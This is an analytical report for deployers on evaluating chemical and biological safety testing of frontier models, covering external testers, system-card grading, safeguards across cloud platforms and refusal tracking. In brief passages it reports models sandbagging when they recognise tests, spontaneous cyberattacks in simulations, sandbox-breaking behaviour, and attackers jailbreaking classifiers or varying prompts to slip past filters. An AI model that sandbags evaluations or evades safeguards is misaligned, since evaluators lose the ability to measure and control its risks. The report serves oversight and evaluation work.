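SecureBio, an outside tester, gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

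SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some had OpenAI's full production safeguards. Others had the system-level biological classifiers turned off but kept the model's own tendency to refuse. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI has not released, had neither of these biological safeguards. The table shows how often each version refused requests on one high-risk benchmark.

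| Version | Biological safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | Model-level only | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | Model-level only | 100% |
| Railfree version | None | 0% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this benchmark with their classifiers off, so 2.1% was a striking change. In some cases the early version replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio judged that the substitution reduced the immediate danger but that the help could still be applied to harmful inputs. It reported the behaviour to OpenAI, which supplied the updated version that refused every request.

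An ordinary customer would never have noticed the problem, because the classifiers in the production versions blocked every request throughout, even when the model itself failed to refuse. That failure would have mattered to anyone who jailbroke the classifiers, and to trusted customers if OpenAI had switched the classifiers off for them. BSA's argument that results lose their relevance once a developer fixes a problem is weak here, because deployers can still learn that a new model may lose a protection its predecessor had, and that testing only the finished product can miss the loss.

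OpenAI knew which benchmark had exposed the weakness before it supplied the new version. The new version's score of 100% on that benchmark shows that OpenAI fixed that behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about how the model responds to other kinds of dangerous requests.

GPT-6.2 Astra did well on knowledge tests but was not a large advance on its predecessor. The early version scored about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability. These scores are refusal-corrected, meaning they count only the questions the model answered, so they describe its ability better than they describe what a customer could get from it.

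SecureBio published a summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release, with a link to a full technical report that includes its results, methods and limitations and a review of the assessment against AEF-1. Customers who adopted the model on launch day had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own card. In the card, which the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed the model at High for biological and chemical capability and reported adjusting the model's refusals for high-risk requests after it had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The quoted passage does not mention SecureBio, and the adjustment may have been a response to a different problem.

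OpenAI had time to respond before any customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, because SecureBio tested its biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited group of trusted organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts on another benchmark, while the best models refused over 90%.

### Testing by governments

The US and UK governments also test models before release. According to a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, their institutes assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both. The tests included LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, so outsiders could learn something about the methods as well as the results.

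In the United States, more companies have since agreed to submit models to NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, before release, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Companies Commit to Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations Through CAISI Partnership*. These agreements are voluntary, and their existence does not show which chemical or biological tests the centre ran on a particular model or what it found.

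In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The finding did not concern chemical or biological risk, but it shows that a government tester can contradict the impression that each new model is safer than the last. The institute published it after GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so customers could not use it in their decisions at launch.

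Governments can compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about what real attackers are trying to do, which private evaluators can rarely do. This secrecy also limits what governments can publish. Both institutes belong to NAAIMES, the international network behind the guidance on automated tests, and can share methods through it, but results that stay inside the network don't help deployers.

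A developer's statement in a system card that a government institute tested the model is weak evidence by itself. It becomes useful if the institute confirms which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether it agrees with the developer's risk rating. The institute could usually confirm all this without revealing test questions or intelligence sources.

### Short access, dependence and shared blind spots

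Outside evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, and three of its scientists spent a combined 22 hours or so questioning the model by hand. They found that harmless-sounding explanations could sometimes weaken its refusals. However, SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically and remained unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. In one set of tasks, the model refused so many requests that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, but only a week with the updated versions.

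Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. The developer decides when to grant access and which versions to provide, and an evaluator may worry that it won't be invited back if its findings are harsh. Philanthropic funding reduces the financial pressure but is unpredictable. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the founding members together. This would weaken the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's verdict, but developers would still control access, and an industry body would still help set up the fund.

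The evaluator and the developer may also make the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum gives the three purposes of outside assessments as confirming a developer's findings, adding an independent method and supplying missing expertise. An assessment that serves one purpose well may not serve another at all. SecureBio helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online note *SecureBio* by hugobowne. If both organisations ran those tests and got the same scores, that would be good evidence that neither had made an error in running them, but no evidence that the tests covered the right dangers.

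Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from preparing its model for them. Google DeepMind took part in a pilot in which, according to three of its researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this as one way to give auditors the access they need as outside access becomes a legal obligation. Secrecy does not help catch a badly chosen test, which would require a second evaluator to start from its own threat model and write different questions.

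Even with these weaknesses, an outsider who sees unpublished evidence can reach a different conclusion from the developer. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

A later METR review shows more directly how withholding material can affect readers' conclusions. As of July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models pursuing their own goals in high-stakes settings as low. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that this rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that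 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with METR about the overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much. Chemical and biological attestations should therefore cover each safeguard that deployers rely on as well as the overall rating.

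## Checking how much a published system card tells you

Most deployers never see a developer's unpublished results, so they have to judge its testing from the system card. They can score the card against STREAM's criteria. When Reed and colleagues applied these criteria to three cards from spring 2025, even a well-documented test met only about half. Newer cards from Anthropic and OpenAI contain more kinds of evidence, but readers still can't easily tell which results would have raised a model's risk rating.

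### Grading an entry

The grader should first cross out any of the 28 criteria that don't apply. For a short-answer test marked by an AI model and with a human comparison group, 23 remain. The grader then scores each remaining criterion 1, 0.5 or 0. Reed and colleagues gave the full point even if an entry lacked a few of the further details.

Suppose Northlake publishes this entry about a later version of Heron:

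> This test measures whether Heron can solve laboratory problems for a novice trying to make a known toxic chemical. Lack of practical skill is a major obstacle for novices, though we cannot tell from a written test whether they would succeed in a laboratory. Three chemists wrote the 80 short-answer questions, and an AI model marked the answers. We tested Heron 3.0 with its filters off, and it averaged 71% over five runs (95% interval for questions of this kind, 61% to 81%). Chemistry graduates averaged 65%. We consider the risk moderate and are keeping the filters on for all customers.

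The table grades it on ten of the 23 criteria.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat model | 1 | Northlake identifies the attacker, the type of agent and the ability, and explains the test's relevance and main limitation |
| Meaning of possible scores | 0 | Nothing on whether any score would be strong evidence |
| Example question | 0 | None |
| Question-writing | 0.5 | Northlake identifies the writers, but not whether anyone checked their answer key |
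| Check on the automated grader | 0 | Nothing on whether anyone compared its marks with a human's |
| Model version | 0.5 | The version has a number, but it may differ from the one on sale |
| Safeguards | 0 | "Filters off" is only part of the minimum, which also covers trained refusals and attempts to get around them |
| Uncertainty | 1 | Gives the interval, what it covers and the number of runs |
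| Human participants | 0 | Gives their qualifications but not how many there were |
| Overall conclusion | 0.5 | Gives the risk level and its effect on the release, but not which tests counted most |

The entry gets 3.5 points out of 10. The zero for safeguards is the most serious for the laboratory-assistant company. If Heron refused 10 of the 80 questions and Northlake counted those as wrong, Heron's score on the questions it answered would be about 81%, which is much further above the graduates' average than the published score. The missing example question is less urgent. Northlake could correct several of the zeros by adding a few words, such as "twelve chemistry graduates".

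Another grader might score the question-writing criterion 0, because "three chemists" gives little detail about who designed the test. A company comparing two developers' cards should therefore have the same people grade both.

### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues' comparison, published in October 2025, covered the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June of that year. STREAM came out in August, so the developers could not have written their cards to fit it.

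The researchers chose one card each from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk and had published enough to grade. Some other developers had released no card for their flagship model, or one with too little about these tests. The findings therefore describe the better end of the industry at that time.

Two researchers graded most tests independently, but only one did the first grading of the Gemini card because time was short. They sent the draft grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before settling the final grades.

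| Card and test | Criteria that earned at least half a point |
|---|---|
| o3, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, most fully reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, most fully reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because different criteria apply to different kinds of test. The figures are also higher than a STREAM score would be, because a criterion that earned half a point counts the same as one that earned a full point.

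The researchers then took the best grade that any test had received on each criterion. On 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test had earned half a point or more, and on eight of those, at least one had earned a full point. A developer could have improved its card a lot by copying what its competitors already did. For example, all three cards reported a version of the same virology test, but each left out something that another included. The table gives the main findings for each group of criteria.

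| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | No card had an example question |
| Test construction | OpenAI explained clearly how it had changed the protocol test, but not how its choice of answer format affected the virology test |
| Elicitation | Basic information was common, but no card had a full description |
| Performance | Only Google labelled the confidence intervals on its virology results |
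| Baseline | OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores on the virology test, but Google did not |
| Interpretation | No card set out concretely which results would have changed the conclusion |

Developers may have left out example questions because they feared helping attackers or letting the questions leak into training data. Reed and colleagues answer that a single question reveals little and that a developer can remove the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a study published in 2024. For elicitation details too sensitive to publish, they recommend an attestation.

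Three cards are a small sample, and the comparison is more than a year old. The researchers felt that cards had become more detailed over time.

### Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) sorts its tests by threshold, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. For three automated tests related to CB-1, Anthropic gives a level above which it considers a result notable. The table shows these tests and the human-run ones.

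| Test | Mythos 5.1's result | Comparison | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Earlier models | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts 0.221; Mythos 5 0.59; Opus 5 0.55 | 0.221 |
| Getting past gene-synthesis companies' screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 targets | Earlier models | All 10 targets, by at least one method |
| Biology experts' ratings of uplift | Median of 2 out of 4 | Same as or lower than Mythos 5 | None |
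| Chemistry experts' ratings of uplift | Two experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; a third gave it 0 | Those two rated it equal to Mythos 5 | None |
| Team exercise on protecting crops | Generalists nearly matched specialists | Specialists who also used the model | None |

The entry on the virology questions is typical. Anthropic describes the threat model and the answer format, and it gives an average score, a 95% interval, the experts' average and the level it considers notable. It doesn't give an example question, the number of questions or any information about who the experts were. For a detailed description of its automated CB-1 tests, Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards, and that referral would earn no credit under STREAM.

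Anthropic had also updated the virology test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but on the new one Opus 5 scored lower than Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and a deployer should not choose between models based on a gap this small.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the gene-synthesis test's automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, so Anthropic plans to stop using it. A reader who saw only the result, "1 of 10", might find it more reassuring than Anthropic does.

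The card is less clear about which version of the model Anthropic tested. It says that all the evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals because refusals had lowered the results. Testing such a version is good practice, but a reader can't tell exactly which scores came from it.

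In its CB-2 decision, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts because it had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Much of the evidence came from exercises with the helpful-only version. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these faults may be worse in that version, so the released model may be somewhat closer to CB-2 than the exercises suggest.

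The team exercise also gives mixed evidence. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. Every team had Mythos 5.1, so the exercise shows how much expertise still matters when people have the model, but it does not measure uplift.

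A company that sells a chemistry assistant would learn less from this card than one that sells a biology assistant. All the automated tests in the chemical and biological section concern biology. The evidence on chemical weapons comes from experts' ratings, which ranged from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable specialist.

A deployer also needs Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), because a system card mainly covers how a new model changes the overall assessment. Anthropic also says that once the matching safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible for Anthropic, but a deployer that plans to use different safeguards may get less evidence about the model's capabilities.

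### The Mythos 5.2 team exercise

On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic again judged that the model fell below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card's account of a larger team exercise, which had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths, with 16 participants in each.

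The graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited loosely relevant papers and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new or important.

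The estimate of 15 days is an opinion, because no team did the work without the model. Participants who had just spent 16 hours relying on it may also have overestimated how much they needed it. But teams reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A group with better software might have done better.

The low feasibility scores are the strongest evidence in this exercise that the model falls short of CB-2. They would be stronger evidence alongside a world-leading specialist's score under the same conditions. If the specialist also scored only 3 out of 10 in 16 hours, the low scores would reflect the time limit more than the model's weaknesses.

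Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but criticises how the company reached it. He argues that the numbers rise with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have risen enough, without making clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He doubts this method will identify in advance a model that crosses CB-2.

Anthropic's earlier cards give a partial answer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic would reconsider its CB-2 judgment if those weaknesses disappeared. The rubric for its expert ratings offers another clue, because a score of 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, which is close to the definition of CB-2. No expert had given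 a model that score by September.

Neither clue is a threshold, because Anthropic has not said how many experts would have to give a 4 or how much the model's judgement would have to improve. It has good reason to avoid a mechanical rule, since the exercises change from one model to the next and experts disagree. But it could publish an indicative result, such as a generalist team producing a plan that graders consider feasible, and explain why if it later decided that the result did not count. The clearest numerical levels are currently for CB-1, which Anthropic already assumes its models have reached.

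### OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists its tests for High biological capability, its tests for Critical biological capability, and its informational tests under separate headings, so a reader can see which decision a test was meant to inform. It also has a change log where the reader can look up later corrections.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better overall on the tests for Critical, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical, partly by developing four scenarios to study in more detail.

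*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But with so few experiments, a small difference between two models would mean little. In another test, the model has to invent methods for prediction tasks in biology, and the methods' accuracy and novelty are graded separately.

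The outside firm Sequitur Research had the model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. The simulation assumed a well-equipped laboratory, so success would be weak evidence that the model could help an attacker working in a garage. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know what result would be concerning. Disclosing this is more useful to readers than leaving it out, but the test can't yet show that the model is below a threshold.

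OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, unpublished information about biological threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards. It withheld the findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas, but published the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at coming up with new threats. Because the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, their verdict doesn't show what a skilled person could get from the model. It also doesn't show whether the model revealed anything sensitive about known threats.

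These results do not agree. Sequitur found large improvements over earlier models, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and the two experts were unimpressed. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. But the tests also measured different things, and a model can become much better at running a laboratory without having better ideas. A deployer whose product controls laboratory equipment should pay most attention to Sequitur's result.

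### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI has clearly improved its virology test. In 2025, it used a single-answer format that hid the difference between o3 and its predecessor. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) now list a multi-select version, the harder kind that SecureBio recommends. OpenAI and Anthropic also both report a test on the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Shared tests make models easier to compare, provided both companies run the same version in the same way.

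Some baselines are stronger too. In a test of RNA sequence design, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with 57 people at the leading edge of machine learning and biology in the United States. This is far more informative than comparing a model only with its predecessor, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI does not show whether Google has caught up.

Anthropic has improved least at stating in advance what would change its conclusion. It already published levels for individual tests in 2025, and Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how such results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating. This is harder now that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on expert exercises, because their results include impressions of judgement and creativity as well as scores.

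Another, newer problem is that a model may recognise a dangerous-capability test and do worse on it than it could. None of STREAM's 28 headline criteria covers this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Readers should check whether the developer looked for this problem, especially when a new model scores lower than an older one.

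### Warning signs

A deployer without time to grade a whole card can start by checking which model version the developer tested. If the card gives only a product name, the developer may have tested an early version and released a later one. Testing several versions over a long period is normal, but the card should give the version for each score. The laboratory-assistant company should compare those versions with the one its contract covers.

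The next thing to check is whether the safeguards were on during the test. If they were, a capability test may measure refusals instead of ability. The score also depends on how the tester counted refusals. SecureBio excluded them from its score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test, so that score isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic also excluded them.

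A score without a baseline can mislead even a careful reader, who might think 58% on the virology test is mediocre when it is more than two and a half times the experts' average. The choice of comparison also matters. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies reporting general capabilities have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.

If a card has no threshold, the deployer can ask the developer which result would have led it to add safeguards or delay the release. An answer like "we look at everything together" is honest but gives the deployer nothing to check when the next model comes out. A threshold that the model passed long ago is not much better, because it no longer affects decisions about safeguards or release.

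The last warning sign is a conclusion that does not follow from the results. A reader can check for this by reading the results first, writing down the risk level they seem to support, and only then reading the developer's. For Mythos 5.1, most readers would probably arrive at CB-1, since the model exceeded the stated level on both virology tasks and the virology questions. They would have more trouble deciding on CB-2, because generalists nearly matched specialists in the team exercise while experts found serious faults in the model's judgement. Anthropic names the faults it considered decisive, so readers can follow its reasoning and disagree with it, which they couldn't do if the card only listed scores and called the risk acceptable.

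## Relying on a developer's results for an unchanged model

A deployer that uses a model exactly as supplied can rely on the developer's CB results only as far as its own product matches what the developer tested. The same model can come with different safeguards for different customers, and those safeguards can change after release. A deployer can check the match in six steps:

1. Match the model version in the system card with the one in the contract, including any second model that answers blocked requests.
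2. Find out which safeguards were on in each test.
3. Find out which of them exist on the channel the product uses, such as a cloud service.
4. Compare the attackers the developer had in mind with the product's own users.
5. Check when the tests took place and whether the safeguards have changed since.
6. Record which findings the product relies on and what the deployer must add.

### One model, two products

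Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that do beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

According to Help Net Security, Fable's classifiers block most biology research requests, and an older model, Opus 5, answers them instead. If the laboratory-assistant company builds on Fable 5.2, Opus 5 may write most of the answers the company's customers care about, so the company needs the system card for Opus 5 as well as the one for Fable and Mythos. It should also ask Anthropic to tell it if this arrangement changes. The arrangement has changed before, since Opus 4.8 was answering the blocked requests when Fable 5 came out in June 2026.

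The company can request Fable 5.2 by its exact model ID, but Anthropic can still adjust the classifiers around the model. A company that sells a chemistry assistant would also want to know whether those classifiers screen for chemistry. The ones on Fable 5 screened for both chemistry and biology, but Help Net Security's account of Fable 5.2 mentions only biology and cybersecurity.

Mythos has safeguards too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, approved life scientists get safeguards designed for professional research, and all the other safeguards stay in place. Cybersecurity firms apply through a separate programme, so they probably don't get the looser biology rules. A customer therefore can't tell from the name Mythos alone which biology safeguards apply. The laboratory-assistant company would also have to ask whether approval covers the universities that buy its product as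 well as its own staff.

### Which safeguards were on during the tests

Anthropic ran its chemical and biological tests on Mythos 5.1, but ran its public benchmarks mostly on Fable 5.1 with the production safeguards on. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, it reported 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's benchmark scores. When the safeguards intervened in a task, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for it on one benchmark and let an Opus model finish it on the others.

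A deployer of Fable should therefore read the chemical and biological results as describing the model behind the filters, not what an ordinary customer receives.

Outside testers of Fable 5 had trouble telling which model had answered their prompts. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a careless tester could attribute Opus's answer to Fable. Testers who connected their own software to Fable got refusals for flagged prompts unless they had enabled a fallback to another model. Companies that build products on Fable may likewise have to choose whether to show customers a refusal or another model's answer.

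### Two scores from one test

Suppose Northlake gives Heron 100 four-option multiple-choice questions with the filters on. Heron refuses 20 and answers 56 of the other 80 correctly. Counting refusals as wrong answers gives a raw score of 56%. Leaving them out gives a refusal-corrected score of 56/80, or 70%. Northlake's rule-out threshold is 60%, so Heron appears to lack the ability based on the raw score but may have it based on the corrected score.

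The corrected score is the better measure of capability, because Heron may have been able to answer the questions it refused. Heron would stay below 60% overall only if it got no more than 3 of the 20 refused questions right, and random guessing would get about 5 right.

Still, 70% is only an estimate. It assumes that Heron would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest, but the refused ones may be harder. If Heron had answered all 100, its score could have been anywhere from 56% to 76%. Because there are only 80 answers, the corrected score also has a 95% interval of about 60% to 80%. Northlake could avoid guessing about the refusals by testing a version of Heron that doesn't refuse.

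For the protected product, the raw score measures how many of these questions a customer would get right by asking Heron once. It applies to the laboratory assistant only if the assistant has the same filters, and it is too low for a customer who rewords refused questions until Heron answers. It is also wrong for a product that falls back on a second model when Heron refuses. If the second model gets 10 of the 20 refused questions right, the customer ends up with 66 correct answers.

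| What happens to the 20 refused questions | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake counts them as wrong | 56% | The filtered product, for a customer who asks once |
| Northlake leaves them out | 70% | An estimate of Heron's ability |
| A second model gets 10 of them right | 66% | A product with a fallback |

Northlake shouldn't compare the 56% with a rule-out threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do. A deployer that finds a score just below a threshold should ask how many questions the model refused.

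### The same model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the filter. Anthropic therefore requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform for Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The platforms differ in who holds the data and who examines it. The table shows the usual arrangements for customers without a special exemption.

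| Channel | Where the data is | Who examines flagged use | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, or its Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Turn on retention |
| Amazon Bedrock | Within Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Amazon staff, since Fable 5.1 | Choose a setting that allows retention and review |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | In the customer's chosen Google region | Google staff; Google and Anthropic both run automated tools | Accept a safety addendum for each project |
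| Microsoft Foundry | Processed in Azure, with Anthropic as data processor | Probably Anthropic, which runs the model | Use an Azure subscription with retention on |

Amazon's arrangement for sharing customer data with Anthropic changed within three months. In June, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. With Fable 5.1, the data can stay inside AWS for review by Amazon staff, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, a developer's blog post. AWS blocks requests to models that require data retention if the customer has chosen to keep no data. The retention rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers Fable 5 and 5.1 by name, so a company that uses 5.2 should ask AWS whether the rule still applies.

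Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for every version of Fable and Mythos and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Its staff may assess flagged prompts, ask the customer to explain them and suspend access if the problem continues. The customer must also follow Anthropic's commercial terms. Google says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must share their data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. A customer on 5.2 should ask which is true for that version.

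Google's stricter monitoring doesn't cover ordinary use of Opus models. The laboratory-assistant company might call Opus 5 directly, since Fable already passes most biology requests to it. On Google's platform, the company would then lose this monitoring.

According to Microsoft, Anthropic runs the model itself on Microsoft Foundry and is responsible for the service guarantees. Microsoft adds optional guardrails to Anthropic's limits. A company using Microsoft's set-up guide answers questions about its product's users, data, tools and actions, then receives recommended controls. Anthropic's published tests don't measure how well the company's chosen guardrails work.

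Keeping the data in separate clouds protects customers' privacy, but it could also make misuse harder to detect. An attacker who splits a project between Bedrock and Google might leave half the evidence with each company. Retention rules also don't determine what happens to a blocked biology request on each cloud, so the laboratory-assistant company should send harmless biology questions through its own product, including some likely to trigger the filter, and check which model answers.

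Anthropic is also introducing a system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated tools look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities, and send any warnings to the customer's own staff for review. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries whose companies could not easily let an outsider read their data.

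This gives the customer more privacy but also more work. A large bank already has staff who watch for insider threats, but a small software company may have nobody who can tell a suspicious biology request from a normal experiment. The system was still in private beta in November 2026, and eligible customers could use Fable without data retention until they adopted the system. Anthropic argues that effective detection requires stored data, so those customers probably had weaker protection in the meantime.

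### Comparing the tested attacker with the product's users

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, but most users of the laboratory assistant are trained biologists who already have equipment and materials. A study showing that a model gives novices little help would provide almost no evidence of how much it helps these biologists. Tests in which experts work with the model are more relevant, even though Anthropic uses them mainly to judge the higher threshold.

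The company sells only to universities and drug firms, so the people it has to worry about are dishonest staff and anyone with a stolen password. Anthropic reports that some attempts to misuse AI models have involved credentials stolen from business customers. The filter might not distinguish a thief using a professor's account from the professor.

If every user reaches the model through the company's single account, the developer may see thousands of people as one large customer. The company should therefore give each user a separate identifier and look for unusual patterns itself.

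### How refusals change after release

A system card describes safeguards at or shortly before launch. To find out what happens later, SecureBio has begun to run its BioTIER benchmark regularly on models from ten developers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts by experts with PhD-level knowledge, in three tiers:

- The highest-risk topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict.
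- Potentially risky biomedical research, which verified researchers should be able to discuss.
- Harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary, which should be open to everyone.

The benchmark measures the share of prompts from the two riskier tiers that a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but would be useless to a biologist.

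The clearest change was in Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November. Its refusal score stayed near 99%. Anyone who tested a biology product on Opus 5.5 in late October would have found the model much more restrictive than it was a week later.

Grok 4.7 changed in a more worrying direction. It refused 88.5% of the risky prompts in early October and about 80% a month later, so the share it didn't refuse rose from roughly one in nine to one in five. But in earlier repeat tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score had risen from 46% to 74%. Most other models have been steady so far.

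SecureBio found that the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 came from blocks outside the model, so the developers had probably adjusted their system-level safeguards. A deployer that checked only the model's version number would have missed these changes. Small changes may be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. A jump of 19 points in a week is less likely to be due to chance, and it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has kept reducing false alarms.

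Anthropic had done the same with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched the model with a deliberately broad biology filter so that people could use the model while Anthropic continued researching a more precise filter. By the release of Fable 5.1, the filter was interrupting harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often. With Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by about another 40%. Anthropic measured the 40% figure in its own apps, so a company that connects its own software to the model may see a different change.

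Narrower filters help the laboratory-assistant company's customers, but each change makes earlier tests of the filter less relevant. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. BioTIER can only partly support this claim, because a model that refuses 99% of a fixed set of prompts may still answer a cleverly reworded one.

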